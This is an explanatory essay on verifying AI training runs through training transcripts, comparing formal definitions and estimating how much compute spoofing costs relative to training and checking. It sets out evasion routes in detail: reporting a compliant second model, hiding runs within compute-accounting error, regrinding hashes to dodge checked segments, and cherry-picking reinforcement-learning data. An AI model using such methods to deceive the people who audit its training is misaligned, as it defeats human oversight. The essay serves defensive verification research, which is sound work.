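# The cost of spoofing a training transcript compared with the cost of training and of verification

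## What a training transcript is and what counts as spoofing one

A training transcript is a record of how a developer trained a machine-learning model. It contains the training data in the order the training program used it, the settings and random seeds of the run, and copies of the model saved along the way. Anyone with the transcript can repeat parts of the training and compare the results with the saved copies. The prover trained the model, or claims to have, and submits the transcript. The verifier checks the transcript and accepts or rejects it. A spoof is a false transcript that a prover makes to pass the check.

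A training transcript is useful only if checking it takes little compute and spoofing it takes a lot. A verifier who repeated every training run in full would need as much hardware as all the developers under its oversight. Spoofing should preferably take more compute than the training run itself, or a dishonest prover would simply spoof the transcript. Researchers have proposed checking schemes since 2021, but for large-scale training none of them combines low-compute checking with a proof that spoofing requires a lot of compute.

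### The parts of a transcript

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the model's outputs on them are (the loss), and works out in which direction to move each weight so that the loss falls. It then moves all the weights a short way in that direction. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, the work that started this line of research, write such a gradient step as

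Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

where Wᵢ stands for the weights after step i, L for the average loss over the batch, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. One pass through the whole data set is an epoch. In their main experiments a small image classifier went through 50,000 images 200 times in batches of 128, which makes 390 steps per epoch and 78,000 steps in all.

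A checkpoint is a full copy of the weights at one moment of the run. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume an interrupted run or go back to the best version of the model. Many training programs also keep running averages of past gradients, and their checkpoints must include these averages because the weights alone aren't enough to continue the run correctly. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is called a segment. For large models each checkpoint may take up terabytes, so the spacing of the checkpoints affects how much storage the scheme needs.

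Training also needs random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and shuffle the data. A pseudorandom generator supplies them by turning a short number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a verifier who has the seed can regenerate the starting weights and the order of the data instead of trusting the prover for them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, writes these parts as T = {M, D, W}. M is everything needed to repeat the run apart from the data: the seed, the loss function and the hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate). D is the ordered sequence of data batches, and W is the set of checkpoints.

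A transcript also needs a fixed end point, the target weights. In a dispute over a published model, these are the model's weights. In Shavit's proposal for government oversight, firmware on each chip would at random moments record a fingerprint of the portion of the weights in the chip's memory, and the developer would later have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Even with every weight rounded to a single bit, that portion has far more than 2^1,000,000 possible values, so an unrelated run will not match it by chance.

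### Why a repeated run ends somewhere else

In practice, two training runs with the same data, settings and seed drift apart and end with different weights, even on chips of the same type. A chip rounds the result of every addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds them. Graphics processors split such sums among many units working in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next. The resulting differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so a difference feeds into the next gradient and can grow.

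Jia and colleagues treat these effects as a random term added at every step. If the terms are independent and follow the same distribution, the uncertainty about the path of the training (its entropy) grows in proportion to the number of steps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the same researchers, call that assumption oversimplified in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, because the noise depends on the weights, the settings and the machine. Even so, the 2021 experiments showed that the drift is real, since a complete repeat of a run could end almost as far from the original as an independently trained model.

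For this reason a verifier retrains one segment at a time rather than repeating the whole run. It loads a reported checkpoint, trains through the segment with the reported data, and measures the distance between its result and the next reported checkpoint. It accepts the segment if that distance is at most a tolerance, δ. The tolerance has to exceed the ordinary noise of a segment, or honest provers would fail, but it also has to stay well below the distance between two unrelated models. Between those limits, raising δ protects honest provers from bad luck but also lets a forger get away with larger errors.

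### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find another file that matches it. A prover who publishes a file's hash therefore makes a commitment, binding itself to the contents before showing them to anyone. Shavit uses this to protect trade secrets. The developer first hands over only hashes of the transcript, and later opens the files inside a sealed cluster of computers that both sides trust, where the verifier's programs can check them.

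Commitments also fix the order of events. If a chip logs the developer's commitment to the data and settings before training starts, the developer cannot pick false data to match the final weights, because it does not yet know them. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that gets a similar effect by computing the seed from the data set itself. Altering the reported data later also changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the batches. This keeps a forger from looking at the weights partway through the run and then designing a batch that pushes them in a convenient direction.

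Such arrangements require the data to exist before the run. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data are created during training. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitments to that case, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the same restriction for Choi and colleagues' protocol.

Hashes also cannot show how close two versions of a checkpoint are. If the verifier's recomputed weights differ from the reported ones in the last digit of a single number, the two hashes will look unrelated. For this reason, Jia and colleagues decided against storing hashes instead of full checkpoints. A commitment shows that a prover has not changed what it reported, but the verifier still needs the weights themselves to check whether they match within a tolerance.

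### Two uses with different suspects

Jia and colleagues had in mind an ownership dispute in which someone steals a model's weights and claims to have trained the model. Only the real trainer has the record of the run, so a court or patent office could ask both parties for a transcript. A model owner who distributes parts of the training to strangers' computers could use the same method to check whether they did the work.

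Shavit asks whether a training run obeyed a rule. An authentic transcript would let a government check how much computation went into a model, what kinds of data it learned from, and what share of the steps used reinforcement learning. The government could also test the resulting weights on benchmarks. Here the suspect is the developer itself, which performed the run and holds the true transcript but may have reason to show a different one. Shavit models the developer as a covert adversary, a party that breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. A rule may also forbid something, such as training on certain data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) points out that systems that trace training data can usually establish only that an item was in the training set, whereas enforcing a ban requires evidence that it was absent.

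In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Jack Clark of Anthropic reproduces the statement in his newsletter, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted over 1,300 signatories. IFP responded in August with recommendations that include preparing verification measures with China. Anyone enforcing a limit on training runs would need some way to establish what each run was, and transcripts are one candidate.

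### Invalid and valid spoofs

A forged transcript can be an invalid spoof, which has at least one step that training could not have produced, or it can consist entirely of valid training steps that are not from the run in question. Suppose a forger reports a short genuine run, jumps from its last checkpoint to weights close to the target, and then adds a few genuine steps. Every segment is real training except the one with the jump. Jia and colleagues call such a transcript "structurally correct" because it has the right form, although its content is false.

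In a valid spoof, every step is genuine training. In the simplest example, the prover does no training and presents the target weights as the random starting point of a run that has not begun. A prover might also cut one long run into many short ones and claim that each started from fresh weights, when it started from the final weights of the run before. Every step would pass recomputation, but the prover would have hidden the total amount of computation. Jia and colleagues call a valid transcript "stochastic" if it differs from the owner's.

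Their list of spoofs has two other entries, which matter less for checking whether a developer kept to a rule. One is an exact reconstruction of the owner's transcript, which would be a true record in such a check. The other is a valid transcript for an altered model that performs as well as the stolen one. It would not produce the target weights, so a verifier who requires them can reject it.

Choi and colleagues start from what a developer might want to hide. The developer may report data it never trained on, or leave out data it did train on. In both cases repeating the reported segment should give the wrong weights, so the spoof is invalid, though the error may be small if the false report concerns only a few examples. The developer may also join checkpoints that no training connects, which is the jump described above. Valid spoofs correspond to what they call "non-uniqueness attacks",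 in which the prover finds different data and settings that would also lead to the target weights.

A verifier who repeated every segment, with a tolerance tight enough to separate noise from forgery, would find every invalid step but would still miss a valid spoof, because each of its segments comes out as the prover said it would. To catch a valid spoof, the verifier needs a constraint from outside the recomputed steps, such as a commitment made before the run. The verifier can also require that the starting weights come from a known generator and a short seed, which rules out both the run that never began and the long run cut into pieces. The original protocol of Jia and colleagues had only a statistical test of whether the starting weights looked random and a requirement that any model used as a starting point come with its own transcript.

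The two kinds are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Fang and colleagues count a proof as valid if the distance between the reported and recomputed weights stays below a tolerance. If the tolerance is generous, some steps that no training produced also meet this definition.

### What the formal definitions require

Definitions of a secure transcript differ in what the adversary knows, what it may spend, and what it has to achieve. Jia and colleagues state theirs as two inequalities about expected cost, meaning the cost averaged over everything random in the process. With C_V for the cost of verifying, C_T for that of training and C_A for that of spoofing, they ask that

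E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T] and E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A].

Under the Proof-of-Learning protocol, a spoof is dishonest if it passes verification and costs less, on average, than training did. A thief who steals the weights but repeats the entire training does not break the scheme, since the stolen weights saved no work. A proof is therefore a claim about work performed.

Fang and colleagues state the condition on spoofing in terms of algorithms. Let E be the average cost of honest training across all valid transcripts that use the data set D and end in the target weights. An algorithm that receives only D and the target weights, and returns a valid transcript, is c-cheap if its expected cost is below c · E, for some c with 0 ≤ c < 1. With c = 0.1, for example, its expected cost is less than a tenth of the average honest cost. If no such algorithm exists for any c, producing a valid spoof costs at least as much,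 on average, as honest training. Fang and colleagues leave open whether such algorithms exist.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, also study theft, but grant the thief more knowledge, including the random seed. They describe a record by the relation

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Aᵢ(Wᵢ, Dᵢ) + zᵢ

where Aᵢ is the training algorithm that computes the update between checkpoints and zᵢ is hardware noise of limited size. The thief has to produce a record for less than the honest trainer spent, measured in running time on a fixed machine. It may also submit its training algorithm as an executable program whose inner workings the verifier cannot easily inspect. That opens a door which Jia and colleagues had closed by requiring algorithms from an approved list: a thief could write a program that quietly pulls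 the weights towards the stolen model whatever the data are.

Shavit's Proof-of-Training-Transcript has a stricter aim. The prover must show the original transcript, or one very close to it. A protocol is J-efficient if the verifier needs at most J time. It is F-hard if no algorithm that takes the true transcript as input can turn it, in less than F time, into a substantially different transcript that the verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂. "Substantially different" means that the data or the settings differ by at least a fixed distance, which for data counts the examples inserted or deleted. An honest transcript must pass with probability above 1 − δ₁. (δ₁ and δ₂ are probabilities here and have nothing to do with the tolerance δ.)

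Choi and colleagues' Proof-of-Training-Data problem concerns only the data, not the settings. For every computationally feasible adversary and every reported data set D that differs from the true one, the verifier must reject with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

| Definition | What the adversary has | What it may spend | Limit on the verifier's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Final weights, architecture, settings and data, but not the seeds or other randomness | Less than the training run | At most the cost of training, on average |
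| Fang and colleagues | Final weights, architecture and data, plus the tolerance and the rule for choosing what to check | Less than a fraction c of the honest cost | None in the definition of c-cheap |
| Chang and colleagues | Final weights, data, algorithms and seed | Less than the honest trainer | None in the model of the attack |
| Shavit | The complete true transcript | Less than F, which may exceed the cost of training | J |
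| Choi and colleagues | True data, settings, checkpoints and final weights | Any feasible amount | None in the definition, though the text asks for much less than training |

Shavit writes that his problem appears to be strictly harder than Proof-of-Learning, and the table shows most of the reason. A thief has to invent a path to the stolen weights, while a developer under inspection already has a true path and can try to edit it. A spoof that takes as much computation as training is pointless for a thief, but a developer who wants to hide a forbidden run might be willing to use twice the computation of the run. The computation needed for training is therefore no longer a natural limit on what an adversary will spend. Choi and colleagues argue that a solution to their problem, Proof-of-Training-Data, would also solve Proof-of-Learning, at least for the amount of work, because whoever can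 verify the data set can work out from its size how much computation the training took.

Verification is also harder in Shavit's setting because an inspector may see a fingerprint of only the portion of the weights that one chip held, which leaves a forger free to invent the rest of the model. Shavit expects this to help the forger little, because the invented layers would have to supply exactly the right signals to the real ones while following a believable training path themselves, but he offers this as an intuition, not a proof. The verifier does have one advantage, which is that the prover must commit to its transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run. An inspectorate can therefore keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

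### Gaps in the definitions

Jia and colleagues place a very weak condition on the verifier. A verifier who repeats every step of the run uses as much computation as the trainer, and so satisfies E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T]. They list as a goal that verification should only "ideally" take less computation than producing the proof. In their actual procedure, the verifier checks Q segments of k steps in each epoch of S steps, so the recomputation takes about Qk/S of the training computation, and the verifier can choose a small Q. But the definition also allows Qk to equal S, in which case the verifier redoes the whole run. Choi and colleagues note that a government that did this would have to spend as much on computation for audits as all AI developers combined. For oversight, the relevant question is how far J can fall below the cost of training.

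Their condition on spoofing has a different weakness, which is that the inequality doesn't include a probability of success. Suppose a method produces a passing spoof at almost no cost nine times in ten, and otherwise costs eleven times as much as training. Its average cost is about 1.1 times that of training, so it meets the condition. But a forger could abandon the attempt whenever the high-cost case arises, and would then have a low-cost method that works 90 per cent of the time. This shortened method violates the condition only if a strategy that sometimes fails counts as a spoofing strategy, which the inequality doesn't specify.

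The notion of a c-cheap algorithm is more exact, but it covers only valid transcripts. Proving that no c-cheap algorithm exists would therefore not rule out spoofs that use jumps or other invalid steps the verifier misses. The definition also compares the forger with honest training on the same data set D. That comparison suits a thief who claims to have trained the stolen model in the ordinary way. A developer who wants to conceal its data, however, needs a path from a different data set to the same weights. Honest training on that data set may hardly ever reach those weights, so its average cost is a poor baseline.

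Chang and colleagues reach firmer conclusions by assuming more. They assume that a thief cannot find training algorithms that reach the target with less computation than the honest ones did, unless those algorithms use the target itself. They also assume that finding data to produce a chosen update always takes more computation than computing that update once, except where the algorithm gives the same update for any data. Both assumptions are plausible, and they give reasons for them, but a sceptic about the cost of spoofing would dispute these two points. Their setting also differs from checking whether a developer followed a rule. Their attack succeeds if the verifier prefers the thief's record to the honest trainer's, and their proposed scheme picks the most convincing of several records. An inspector usually has one transcript from one developer and no honest rival's record to compare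 it with.

Shavit's wording allows some spoofs that it presumably should rule out. If δ₂ is 0.01, only spoofs with more than a 99 per cent chance of passing count against the protocol. But a developer could report a short genuine run on harmless data, jump to the last checkpoint before the target weights, and report the final segment truthfully. A verifier who re-runs a random half of the segments would miss the jump half the time. Because that is below the 99 per cent threshold, the protocol could still qualify as F-hard, even though the spoof takes almost no compute.

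How serious this is depends on the source of the randomness. If the outcome depends on the forger's own random choices, and the checking procedure is public, the forger can test its spoofs in private and submit only one that passes. If each spoof has an even chance of passing, seven attempts give a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one will. The definition therefore does cover this forger, though the forger has to make seven attempts and run seven private checks. If the outcome depends on which segments the verifier will pick later, private testing does not help, and the spoof stays outside the definition. Even odds of exposure may be enough to deter a covert adversary, since it cheats only if it expects to appear compliant, and the wording could be defended on that basis. But deterrence depends on the penalty for cheating and the gain from it, and the definition includes neither.

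The rejection requirement of Choi and colleagues closes this gap, because any δ₂ below one half excludes a spoof that passes half the time. As written, however, the requirement is too strict in another respect, since it applies even to a data set that differs from the true one in a single example. Choi and colleagues concede that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss differences of that size, and in practice they aim to catch spoofs that change a substantial fraction of the data. Their definition also has no counterpart to F. It refers only to "any feasible adversary", so it cannot express whether spoofing costs three or ten times as much as training.

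The two definitions are complementary. A workable combination keeps Shavit's J, F and minimum distance between the true and false transcripts, and takes the rejection rule from Choi and colleagues. Under this combination, any spoof that differs from the true transcript by at least the minimum distance and took less than F time to build passes with probability at most δ₂. A verifier would want J to be far less than the time the training run takes, and F to be more.

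## How high the cost of spoofing can go

The cost of any method that produces an accepted spoof is an upper bound on the cost of spoofing, since a dishonest prover can always use that method, though another may cost less. This upper bound depends mostly on what the verifier has fixed before the prover submits its transcript. If the verifier has no independent record of the weights, a spoof costs at most about one more training run. If the verifier has such a record and also controls how the run begins, the simplest remaining method can cost far more than training did.

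### When the verifier has no record of the weights

Suppose a developer trains a model in breach of a rule, and nobody outside the company knows the resulting weights. The developer can train a second model that obeys the rule and submit the transcript of that run instead. Every step in the transcript is genuine, so it passes every check. This isn't a spoof under Shavit's definition, which takes the target weights as given, but it would still deceive an inspector.

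The cost is easy to estimate in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses a common approximation. For a model with N weights, ordinary training takes 6N FLOP per token (a word or fragment of a word). Reinforcement learning takes 8N per token, because the model first has to generate the text, at 2N, before training on it. Take a model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens of text and then on 1 trillion tokens of its own attempts at tasks:

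6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ + 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²⁴ + 0.8 × 10²⁴ = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

How much the developer has to add depends on where in the run it broke the rule.

| What the rule forbids | What the developer trains for the inspector | Extra FLOP | Share of the forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain texts in the initial training data | A complete second model | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Certain tasks in reinforcement learning | A second reinforcement-learning stage, from the same pretrained weights | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
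| Any run above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing (it reports the first half of the initial training) | 0 | 0% |

Spoofing therefore takes the developer at most one full training run. If the breach comes late, the two models can share all the training before it. Evading a limit on total computation takes no extra computation, because the early part of a long run is itself a short run. The developer could also make the second model smaller, if a small model would not raise suspicion.

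*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes compute accounting, a check that works against this method without any record of the weights. The verifier estimates how much computation the developer's chips performed and compares it with what the declared runs required. The transcript of the second model accounts only for that model's computation, so the developer still has to hide the forbidden run within the error of the estimate. If the chips perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year and the estimate may be off by 10 per cent, the developer can hide 10²⁵ FLOP, which is enough for the whole forbidden run. With an error of 5 per cent, the developer can hide only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too little for the whole run but enough for a forbidden reinforcement-learning stage of 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

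Errors of this size are plausible. According to Baker and colleagues, a chip may run at from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the work. If the verifier counts chip-hours and assumes that training ran at 40 per cent of peak when it ran at 50, the developer can hide a fifth of its chip time. The verifier can avoid this by assuming a high efficiency, but then honest developers with slower code cannot account for all their hours.

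Accounting for a prover's computation also limits how much it can use for forgery. If the declared runs explain nearly all the computation, and none of them was used to build a spoof, the prover has little left for one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might then assume a spoof used no more computation than the declared run would have taken. Under that assumption, spoofing would only need to cost slightly more than training, whereas Shavit wants it to cost as much as possible.

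### When the verifier knows the target weights

A hash of the final weights, or a snapshot of them from a chip, rules out the second model, so the false transcript has to end at the weights that the forbidden run produced. Spoofing can still take little compute, because the prover can claim that those weights are a random initialization and that training never began. To prevent this, the verifier also has to control the starting weights.

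Suppose it does, and suppose it would notice any invalid step. The obvious method left is blind search. The prover trains on false data from one random start after another until a run happens to end within the tolerance of the target. If each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the prover needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is

C/p.

If C is 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and p is one in a million, C/p is 6.8 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The true p is probably far smaller, since Fang and colleagues found that even for small image classifiers, independent training runs end with weight vectors that are further apart than they are long.

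However, C/p is the cost of one strategy, not a lower bound on the cost of spoofing. A prover who could recognise hopeless attempts after 1 per cent of the training could abandon them and cut the cost to about a hundredth of C/p. A prover who could design data that steer the weights to the target might need only one attempt. Nobody has proved that such shortcuts don't exist.

For a related strategy there is a small theorem. Fang and colleagues consider a prover who keeps drawing honest transcripts, all of which end at the target weights, until one turns up whose cost is at most a fraction c of the average cost E. If V is the variance of the cost, each draw succeeds with a probability of at most

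P = V / ((1 − c)² E²),

and the prover needs at least log(1/3) / log(1 − P) draws for a two-in-three chance. Say the cost varies by about 10 per cent around its average (one standard deviation) and the prover wants a transcript at half the average. Then P is 0.04 and the prover needs at least 27 draws, so it would pay for about 27 runs to save half of one. The calculation also grants the prover the hardest part, which is to reach the target weights at all. But it applies only to a prover who samples honest runs, and a forger has no reason to restrict itself to those.

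### What each advance measure takes away from the prover

Several proposals make a false transcript harder to construct by fixing parts of the run before the prover knows how it will end. Each proposal removes a different choice that the prover could otherwise make.

A commitment to data and settings prevents the developer from choosing them after seeing the result. In Shavit's version, the chip logs the commitment before training. The developer can still log several plans and later reveal the one that is easiest to fit to the weights, so a verifier should count the commitments and ask for the run that belongs to each. Fang and colleagues point out that commitments also help in ownership disputes, because a forger who must commit to all the data has to create it for every step and cannot wait to see which few steps the verifier will check.

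Certified seeds remove the choice of starting weights and of the order of the data. Choi and colleagues compute the seed s from a data set of items d₁ to dₐ as

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand )

where H is a hash function, ∘ joins two strings end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number that the prover may choose, so that it can repeat an experiment with different randomness. One public generator turns s into the starting weights and another turns it into the order of the data. A developer therefore cannot take its true transcript, exchange the forbidden documents for harmless ones and leave the rest in place, because the seed of the edited data set would put almost every example somewhere else.

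A prover could still rearrange examples within a segment unless the verifier re-runs it. To check the order of examples with little compute, Choi and colleagues use a statistical test of which examples the model has memorised at each checkpoint. The test can show whether an example belongs to the reported segment, but not where in the segment the training program used it.

Timestamps stop a forger from working backwards from a finished model. In an ownership dispute, a dated record of the owner's transcript defeats a thief who later submits a copy of it or builds a new transcript that ends at the same weights. For oversight, the verifier needs to date the steps within a run. Baker and colleagues suggest making the computation depend on a value that the verifier supplies partway through, which shows that the prover produced the later results after receiving it. If the prover also shares intermediate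 results at regular intervals, the verifier knows the latest date each one could have been produced. A forger would then have to build the false transcript during the true run, without knowing the final weights of either. It could still train a compliant second model in parallel and report that one on time.

Weight snapshots prevent a developer from reporting a different model, because the transcript has to lead to the shard (part of the weights) that the chip recorded. The chip has to take them at random moments, or the developer could load false weights just before each one. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days. The example run of 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 79,000 chip-days at the full speed of the chips in his calculations (about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and produce nearly 8,000 snapshots. Such logging doesn't yet exist in the form he needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International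 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away.

### What a prover gains by trying many data sets

A prover that must use certified seeds can still try as many as it likes. The 32-bit number s_rand already gives it about 4.3 billion seeds for each data set, and any change to the data gives 4.3 billion more. A data set with a billion documents has a billion variants that lack just one of them. Choi and colleagues suggest computing the seed with a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two hashes below it, so changing one of the billion documents requires only about thirty new hashes.

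Searching through values of the random seed s_rand for starting weights close to the target gains a spoofer almost nothing when the model has many weights. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution, the cosine between the best of K random starts and the target is roughly √(2 ln K / d), where d is the number of weights. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.) For all 4.3 billion values of s_rand and a model with 100 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00002. If the start and the target have about the same length as vectors, the best start is about 0.001 per cent closer to the target than a typical one. Squaring the number of seeds would increase the cosine only by a factor of √2.

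The prover could instead train from each seed and see where the run ends, but each trial would cost C. Extra data sets allow more attempts without making any one more likely to succeed, so the expected cost stays at C/p.

Retrying does help if the prover can influence which segments the verifier checks. Suppose the verifier re-runs each segment with 10 per cent probability and derives its choice from a hash of the transcript. A transcript with 100 false segments passes with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The prover can change an irrelevant byte, recompute the hash and see which segments would be checked. It will find a version that passes after about 38,000 tries on average. The search takes negligible computation.

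A verifier can prevent this by choosing the segments with randomness that doesn't exist until the prover has committed to the transcript. *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking scientists' training runs, uses the hash of the next block in a blockchain. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for paying a provider to train a model, the provider has to commit to its saved states before the protocol samples the intervals to check. The public task description also fixes the batch order before training starts, so the provider cannot experiment with orders either.

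### Why a suitable seed may be hard to find

The compute needed for blind search depends on p, and Choi and colleagues argue informally that p is extremely small when the seed determines the starting weights. They suggest that a prover would need a super-polynomial number of attempts, one that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of weights.

The hidden units of a neural network, the elements between its input and its output, are interchangeable within a layer. Swapping all the incoming and outgoing weights of two units in the same layer changes the list of weights, but the network still gives the same output for every input. A layer with b units has b! possible orders, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ for b = 100, and each further hidden layer multiplies the number.

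Let R(W₀) be the weights that training produces from the start W₀, and let P be any reordering of the units. The usual training methods treat all the units in a layer alike, so

R(P(W₀)) = P(R(W₀)).

Training from reordered starting weights gives the same final weights, reordered in the same way. The usual ways of drawing starting weights also make W₀ and P(W₀) equally likely, so a run is as likely to end near any reordering of the target weights as near the target itself.

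Suppose that K of these reorderings, including the original, all lie more than 2r apart, where r is the largest distance at which the verifier would accept a match. A run can then end within r of at most one of them. Since it is equally likely to end within r of each, the chance that it ends within r of the target is at most 1/K. If K is close to 10¹⁵⁷, no prover will find a suitable seed by trial and error.

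The algebra is sound for standard networks and training methods, but the distance condition is an assumption. Choi and colleagues state it for the weights that training typically produces, and they leave open what would guarantee it. They also give cases where the conclusion fails. A linear model has no hidden units to reorder, and training it leads to nearly the same weights from any starting point. A two-layer network can be set up so that training on examples with the label 0 always drives every weight to zero, so reordering the weights has no effect. Anyone who holds a particular model's weights can test the condition by reordering them and estimating the distances.

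Other steps in the argument are also heuristic. It treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal function that returns a fresh random number for every new input, but no real hash function does this. It also leaves out hardware noise and the prover's choice of settings. The seed depends on the data but not on the settings, so a prover that hasn't committed to its settings beforehand could look at the certified starting weights and then pick a convenient learning rate for every step.

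The argument's largest gap is that it covers only runs in which every update follows from the reported data. A verifier who tolerates small errors will also accept a run that the prover nudges towards the target in each segment. Such nudges favour one order of the units over the others, so the limit of 1/K no longer applies. The argument therefore supports a high cost for guessing seeds, but not for forging a transcript by other means.

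### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a developer can commit in advance to the tasks and the program that scores the model's attempts, but not to the attempts, which do not exist yet.

This exception matters more as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement-learning compute was 3.75 per cent of initial training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reports that reinforcement-learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. If DeepSeek used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning and left the initial training unchanged, reinforcement learning would make up 27 per cent of the total. In small experiments reported in *Understanding Reasoning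 from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning also rose, from 5 to 32 per cent for a model with 20 million weights, as the compute budget grew. Larger models in the study, however, gained little on one measure from additional reinforcement learning. Neither paper gives the share for a current frontier model, but advance commitments leave out a growing part of training.

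Choi and colleagues have a partial answer for data that arrive in instalments. The prover computes a new seed from each instalment and uses it to order that instalment. This works as long as each instalment is too large for the prover to search through the possible orders. The method suits data from outside, such as a monthly delivery of news articles. But in reinforcement learning the developer's own model generates the data, so a forger could produce many attempts and keep the ones that move the weights in a useful direction.

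The value that Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply during a run could also help here. If it set the random seed for generating the attempts, the current weights, the task and the seed would together determine each attempt. The verifier could then regenerate the attempts and reject any that the developer had picked by hand. Checking would take 8N FLOP per token instead of 6N. The method also needs reproducible text generation, which Baker and colleagues think developers could achieve at low cost. It would not work directly where human raters give the scores or the model uses outside services, since the verifier cannot repeat those.

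### Runs that nobody reports

A developer with enough unmonitored chips can train the forbidden model on them and submit no transcript for it, so the cost of spoofing is zero however secure the transcript scheme is. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which they divide into unexplained use of known data centres and hidden data centres.

For chips that do log snapshots, random inspection can find unreported runs. Shavit calculates that if an owner has 100,000 chips and the threshold is about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of at least twice the threshold within thirty days of its end. For 10 million chips worldwide, each more powerful, he estimates 232,000 inspections a year, which he thinks about 232 inspectors could manage. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors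 in 2021.

These figures depend on knowing where the chips are. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. His scheme would also have to exempt some chips, because data centres use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from AI training. The scheme therefore cannot reliably detect training runs small enough to be done on unmonitored chips.

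### Snapshots of part of a model

A snapshot also covers only part of the model's weights. If a developer spreads 100 billion weights evenly over 1,000 chips, each chip holds 100 million of them, or 0.1 per cent. A forger who has to match a snapshot of one chip can make up the other 99.9 per cent.

Shavit's reasons for expecting this to be difficult assume that the shard contains weights from more than one layer. Such a shard is itself a small neural network, and the forger needs a believable training history for it. If a chip holds only part of a single layer, this reasoning doesn't apply, and the forger has much more freedom to choose the signals that enter and leave that part.

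An inspector can leave less room for spoofing by sampling several chips from the same run. Their snapshots show different parts of the model, or shards, at different times, and a false transcript would have to match all of them. How many shards would be enough is an open question and probably depends on how the developer divided the model among its chips.

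## Why no minimum cost of spoofing has been proved

A minimum cost of spoofing must hold for every method of forgery, including those nobody has thought of yet, so establishing one takes a mathematical proof rather than a list of failed attacks. An unconditional proof relies on no unproven assumptions. A conditional proof shows that anyone who could forge transcripts with little compute could also solve another problem that experts have long failed to solve quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. Most of modern cryptography rests on conditional proofs, but researchers have not yet found either kind of proof for training transcripts.

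### False transcripts exist

Forgery would be impossible if no false transcript led to the target weights. A simple count rules this out. If each token is one of 65,536 possibilities, it takes 16 bits, so 10 trillion tokens of training text take 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and there are 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹⁴ possible data sets. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has only 1.6 × 10¹² bits, so there are only 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹² possible final models.

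If the hardware is exactly reproducible, the settings are fixed and the seed comes from the data, each data set produces exactly one model. Even then, data sets far outnumber models, so nearly every data set produces the same final weights as a vast number of others. Most of these others are gibberish, which a verifier could reject. But even if sensible text had only one bit of freedom per token, sensible data sets would still far outnumber models. False transcripts therefore exist, and the forger's difficulty is finding one. Any proof of security has to show how much computation that search requires.

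### What an unconditional proof would imply

Computer scientists call a yes-no problem easy, and put it in the class P, if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which is written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

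Forging a transcript for an efficient verifier is an NP search problem under three conditions. The problem must be defined for every input length n, where the input is everything the forger receives: the data, the settings, the target weights and, in Shavit's version, the true transcript. Acceptable transcripts must be no longer than some fixed power of n. The verifier's program must run in polynomial time and use no information that the forger lacks.

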